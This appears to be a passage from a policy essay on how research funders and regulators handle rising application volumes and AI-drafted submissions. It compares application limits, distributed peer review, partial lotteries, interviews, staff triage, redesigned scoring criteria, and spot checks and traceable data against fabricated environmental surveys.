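NIH's workload has kept growing. It reviewed a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 meetings of its advisory councils, which give the final advice on awards, and expected substantially more for January 2027. The total might have been higher without the limit, and a lapse in government funding in 2025 had disrupted the review schedule. But hardly any applicants reach the limit, so it can do little to slow growth in applications from everyone else.

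Conferences have the same problem. The machine-learning conference ICLR limits authors to 20 papers for 2027, although fewer than 0.2% of its authors submitted more than that to the previous conference (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). Their paper, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, simulates a much stricter limit of two papers per lead author. In the simulation, the limit saved 24% of reviewers' hours, but about 6% of the best papers (the top 3%) were never reviewed because their authors chose to submit others instead.

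ICLR also limits people who have never published at a major conference to one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. In the simulation, this rule blocked 3.6% of papers. Newcomers led 76% of the blocked papers, although they made up only about 29% of authors. The blocked papers were about as good as the others. Arbuzov and colleagues are promoting their own review system. They had to assume how closely an author's ability predicts the quality of each paper, but their conclusion about newcomers held when they changed that assumption.

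The ERC limits reapplications by people who did badly. An applicant who gets a C, the lowest grade, in the first stage of one of its main individual competitions cannot apply for the next two years, and one who gets a B cannot apply for one year. On April 16, 2026, the ERC announced that it would extend each ban by a year. ERA Portal Austria (2026) reports that the ERC had already advised researchers to consider whether their proposals were ready, with limited effect.

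The longer bans would have applied to people who had submitted proposals under the old rules. Researchers protested, and 13 days later the ERC restored those rules for the main individual grants (ERC, 2026). It kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups. A poor grade in an individual competition can now bar a researcher from applying for one. The ERC has left open what it will do in 2028.

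A reapplication ban can reduce volume much more than NIH's limit because it affects many rejected applicants. It also gives people a reason to wait until an idea is ready, since a premature application risks a ban and AI does not reduce that risk. But it makes reviewers' mistakes more harmful. If a panel wrongly gives a good proposal a C, its author loses the current competition and the next two, or the next three under the abandoned plan.

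UKRI mostly limits applications by institution. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) gives two recent examples. One call based each organisation's limit on the number of research staff it had entered in the national assessment of university research. Another, for doctoral training, allowed each organisation to lead only one application.

This kind of limit moves part of the work to universities. Suppose 50 universities each have ten researchers who want to apply, and each university may submit one application. UKRI receives 50 applications instead of 500, but every university has to choose one proposal from ten. Universities can save time by asking researchers for a page instead of a full application. Salmon quotes an earlier review for UKRI, which found anecdotal evidence that universities are less experienced at some parts of selection and may choose badly. The limit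 also excludes the second-best proposal at a strong university, even if it is better than anything another university submits.

### Applicants as reviewers

Distributed peer review adds reviewers instead of limiting applications. Everyone who applies to a call must review several of the other applications, so each additional applicant is also an additional reviewer.

UKRI tried this on a call for fellowships. Decisions came about three months sooner, cutting the time by 53–65% compared with typical UKRI calls, according to the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*. In a survey, 84% of applicants said the process had expanded their knowledge of the field. But Coe reports in *Metascience comes of age* that about two-thirds of respondents strongly doubted it would find appropriate reviewers for their own applications. UKRI compared one call with others, so some of the time saving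 may reflect differences between the calls.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private research funder in Germany, ran a better comparison by putting about 140 proposals in the humanities and cultural studies through distributed review and an ordinary panel at the same time. Distributed review took six weeks and the panel took 13–14, according to Social Science Space's *Could distributed peer review better decide grant funding* (2025).

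Individuals in the German trial spent about 60% less time reviewing than under the panel system, according to RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*. But each proposal received at least three times as much attention in total, because many more people took part. Distributed review therefore shortened the wait and relieved the panel by spreading more work among the applicants.

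Of the ten proposals that distributed review selected, eight also reached the panel's final stage, which is reasonable agreement. But Stafford, one of the trial's researchers, writes in his commentary *Distributed Peer Review* that a second run would very probably have picked different winners, just because different applicants would have read each proposal. He adds that ordinary panels have the same weakness, citing a Dutch study in which two panels agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

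Adding reviewers can make average scores more consistent. In the UKRI pilot, consistency, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, close to the increase expected if their errors were independent. Few funders could find nine outside experts for each proposal, but distributed review can use nine applicants as reviewers. In the German data, however, Stafford reports that no number of additional reviews would have produced a stable ranking, and he suspects that reviewers were applying different standards. If some reviewers care mainly about methods and others about social impact, a precise average still does not settle which matters more.

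One objection to having applicants review each other is that they have a reason to mark rivals down. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues write in *A Computational Method to Address Strategic Behavior in Peer Review* that people who review competitors for a fixed number of places are known to manipulate their reviews. The incentive is weaker in larger competitions. Suppose 100 people compete for 20 awards, and a losing applicant's low score knocks out a proposal that would have won. The award then goes to whoever was in 21st place. If the reviewer has no idea where her own proposal ranks among the 80 losers, her chance of getting that award is one in 80. With ten applicants and two awards, it would be one in eight.

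Stafford and his colleagues found no sign of this behaviour in the German trial. He thinks most applicants acted in good faith and did not know enough about the other scores to cheat effectively. This may change as people gain experience with the system. A funder can remove the direct incentive by splitting applicants into two groups with separate budgets and having each group review the other's proposals. A low score then cannot help the reviewer's own application, although friends in different groups could still trade favours.

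Some remedies create new problems. In a 2013 pilot, the NSF raised the rank of applicants' own proposals if their reviews agreed with other reviewers'. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) warns that this could favour uncontroversial proposals. An applicant who sees great promise in an odd idea does better by giving it the middling score she expects everyone else to give.

Distributed peer review works better when applicants have overlapping expertise. It began with telescopes, where applicants all know the same instrument. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón et al., 2022) describes a round at the ALMA observatory in which over 1,000 reviewers assessed 1,497 proposals. About 90% of assignments matched the reviewer's expertise, and applicants rated comments from students about as highly as those from senior researchers. In a call open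 to all of medicine or all of the humanities, a proposal in a narrow field, such as Egyptian hieroglyphs, may have no other applicant qualified to review it.

Distributed review could also discourage careless applications. If applicants must spend eight hours reviewing for each application they submit, submitting a quick AI draft is no longer almost effortless. But they could have a model write the reviews too, and the funder would then receive AI-written reviews of AI-written applications.

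### Partial lotteries

A partial lottery addresses a different problem, which is that reviewers often cannot tell good proposals apart. The funder sets a minimum standard, has experts decide which applications meet it, and draws the winners at random from those. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council among the funders that have used partial lotteries.

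The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, introduced a lottery for its £10,000 Small Research Grants in 2022. Its *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported early signs that winners came from a wider range of ethnic backgrounds and institutions. After four rounds, the academy's chief executive said that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). Rejected applicants also seemed to accept the outcome more readily, perhaps because losing a draw is not a judgement on their work.

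These are comparisons over time, so other changes may have contributed. They also provide little evidence about the quality of the research. The UK Metascience Unit ran its own trials and simulations and concluded that there is not enough evidence to call partial lotteries highly effective.

The results of a lottery among all proposals above the threshold can be hard to defend, because a proposal that barely passes may win while a clearly better one loses. Suppose 60 of 100 applications pass, the funder can support 20, and the reviewers' ranking is correct. A draw among all 60 would fund about 7 of the best 20. If the funder instead chose the top ten directly and drew the other ten winners from the next 20, it would fund about 15.

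Coe objects that even a small difference in scores is some reason to prefer one proposal to another. He asks why a funder that ignores a gap of 0.2 marks should not also ignore a gap of one mark, or ten. A funder could answer by measuring how much scores vary between reviewers and holding the draw only among proposals whose order that variation could have changed. Which position is better would still depend on whether funders could afford more reviews, which would narrow the group in the draw.

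AI drafting makes it more important where a funder sets the minimum score for entering a lottery. About 95% of proposals for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships met the minimum score in the 2025 call. If the European Commission had held a draw among all those proposals, each would have had about a one-in-ten chance, and a passable text would have done as well as an excellent one. Language models are very good at producing passable text. Such a draw would also encourage people to submit as often as they could, unless the funder limited entries.

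### Interviews, track records and larger awards

UKRI plans to interview applicants for higher-risk awards where it wants more assurance. Interviews are an obvious response if reviewers can learn less about applicants from their proposals than they used to. A panel can ask an applicant what she would do if her control experiment failed, and she has to answer without a model's help.

Interviews take so much time that funders can use them only for a shortlist. If five panel members interview each of 40 applicants for half an hour, the interviews take 100 hours of their combined time. Interviews can also bring back a disadvantage that AI reduces in written applications, because a scientist who writes English well with a model's help may still struggle to speak it under pressure. The panel would need to distinguish weak understanding from weak English. There is little evidence yet on how well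 interviews identify applicants who would carry out their projects well.

Panels could also rely more on applicants' past work, although this favours people who have already had funding. Trattner and LaRosa note that Rees and Wilsdon, who propose this, include protections such as money set aside for particular groups. But an applicant who wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers may have no dataset to show because nobody has ever funded one.

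Trattner and LaRosa suggest small preparation grants for newcomers. The funder would judge proposals by the uncertainty they could resolve, such as whether a missing dataset can be built. The grants would give newcomers a chance to produce evidence other than good prose. However, newcomers would first have to apply for them, and the funder would have to prevent another flood of AI-drafted applications.

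UKRI also wants to give larger and longer awards for research on government priorities. This would reduce the number of competitions it runs, but Salmon points out that it would raise the stakes of each one. He quotes Hetan Shah, the British Academy's chief executive, as saying that in the humanities and social sciences "bigger isn't always better". A historian may need only a few months in an archive.

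Larger awards alone may not reduce the number of applications. In the earlier example from contest theory, ten awards worth 100 each attracted all 100 possible applicants, because a 10% chance of winning was worth 10. If the funder instead offered two awards worth 500 each, a 2% chance of winning would still be worth 10, so the same 100 people would apply, but eight fewer would win. Longer awards are more promising, because someone funded for ten years has less reason to apply again after three.

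### Sorting by staff and reviewers

UKRI is working with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland to test whether its own staff can reject weak applications before experts see them. Staff can respond quickly and apply the same rules to every application, but they may know little about a specialised topic. Applicants whose good ideas look strange to a generalist are most at risk of being wrongly rejected.

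Stafford suggests that it may be easier to agree on which proposals cannot work than on which are best. If so, staff might safely remove the worst 10%. But AI may leave them less to remove, because the faults that staff can easily catch, such as a missing work plan or an incoherent budget, are among the first that a model fixes. The tidied proposal may still have a fatal scientific problem, which takes an expert to find.

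According to an internal memo quoted in Good Science Project's *Recent Metascience News/Links*, the NSF will allow as few as one outside review instead of three, no longer convene panels routinely, and give programme managers more authority to recommend awards. This would save reviewers a lot of time, but an applicant's chances would depend more heavily on one manager and perhaps one reviewer.

NIH reviewers still sort the applications. Committees usually discuss about half of them, but for January 2027 most will discuss only 30–35%. With 35,000 applications, that means about 11,000 discussions instead of 17,500. NIH will label the middle third "competitive but not discussed" and still consider them for funding. A good application that just misses discussion can therefore still be funded, but no reviewer will have the chance to persuade the others that they have misread it.

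### Changing the questions at Innovate UK

A funder can also change what it asks reviewers to score. *Rebuilding the Assessment System* (Salter and Salandra, 2026) describes how Innovate UK redesigned its assessment of business projects between 2017 and 2026. It draws on the staff who run the system and the research team that advised the agency.

Innovate UK had scored applications on ten equally weighted criteria, with only minor changes since the early 2000s. An audit of 34,869 evaluations found little sign of favouritism by location, gender or other characteristics, but the ten scores amounted to a single judgement. An assessor who liked a project apparently tended to mark it up on every criterion, from the size of its market to its management of risk.

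Ten scores can therefore contain much less information than they seem to. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging all ten reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent scores. The applicant still has to write ten answers, though a language model makes that easy.

Most of the 15 foreign and international agencies the team compared used four or five criteria. Innovate UK chose five areas: why the project matters, what it is, how the company will do it, the company's commercial plans, and its finances and value for money. Assessors tried the new questions on existing applications. The agency also surveyed assessors and applicants in a competition for women entrepreneurs, and both groups broadly welcomed the change.

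Their approval is encouraging but does not show that assessors now choose better projects. The redesign began five years before ChatGPT, so it was not a response to AI. Salter and Salandra report that four in five applicants now use generative AI to prepare their bids. A plausible application therefore takes much less work to write but as much work to assess as before, and they acknowledge that the new questions do not solve this imbalance. A strict ban would be disruptive because it would affect most of the companies that apply.

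### Checks for environmental review and licensing

Most of these reforms do not suit threshold review. An agency cannot use a lottery to choose among dams that meet the legal standard, and it has no reason to reject a sound mine application because the company has already submitted six others. Distributed review would let developers judge their competitors' permit applications. The agency mainly needs to find out whether the submitted document is accurate.

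Spot checks can deter invented data if the penalty is large enough. In the earlier example of a wetland survey, AI reduced the cost of an honest report to 32 and the cost of an invented one to 2. A consultant who cares only about money will invent the survey unless the expected penalty is greater than the 30 he saves. If the agency checks one survey in ten and always recognises a fake, the penalty has to exceed 300, or ten times the cost of the fieldwork. If it checks one in 50, the penalty has to exceed 1,500. Sending the document back for correction would be far too weak, since the consultant would only have to do the survey he skipped.

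Checking only the text of a report cannot expose invented data that is consistent, so an agency could require consultants to link every number to field notes, location records or original photographs. An inspector could then trace a frog count to a particular pond on a particular morning. AI can invent notes and photographs too, but it is harder to make them agree with outside evidence such as weather records or a visit to the pond. The extra record-keeping would cost honest consultants money, and the burden would probably be greatest for small firms.

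Having a named person take responsibility also helps. A biologist could sign a statement that she surveyed the marsh on May 4 and 5 and has read the finished wildlife chapter. That would be more useful than a promise that AI did not "substantially" write the chapter, because an inspector can check where she was on those dates. It would also protect her from a colleague who changes her findings without telling her.

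Monitoring after approval can catch mistakes that nobody noticed earlier. If a company predicted that its dam would leave enough water for fish, the agency can measure the stream and require the company to release more if there isn't enough. The agency can also learn which consultants' predictions tend to fail. But monitoring comes too late for a wetland that the builders have already drained.

Regulators already use several of these methods, mostly for reasons unrelated to language models. US law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. Under the Clean Air Act, a company official must certify that an application for a major air-pollution permit is true, accurate and complete, and large plants often have to monitor their emissions afterwards. The Food and Drug Administration inspects clinical trial sites and compares reported results with the original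 records.

Rules specific to AI drafting are much rarer, and most of those that exist cover other situations. The Interior Department's requirement for human oversight applies to its own staff. NIH has announced explicit penalties that apply after approval, but it is a funder, and its main rule concerns how much of an application AI developed. No environmental or licensing regulator appears to have required traceable data or introduced routine spot checks because of AI drafting. An agency would not need an AI detector to do either, because a fabricated bird survey is false whether a person or AI wrote it.
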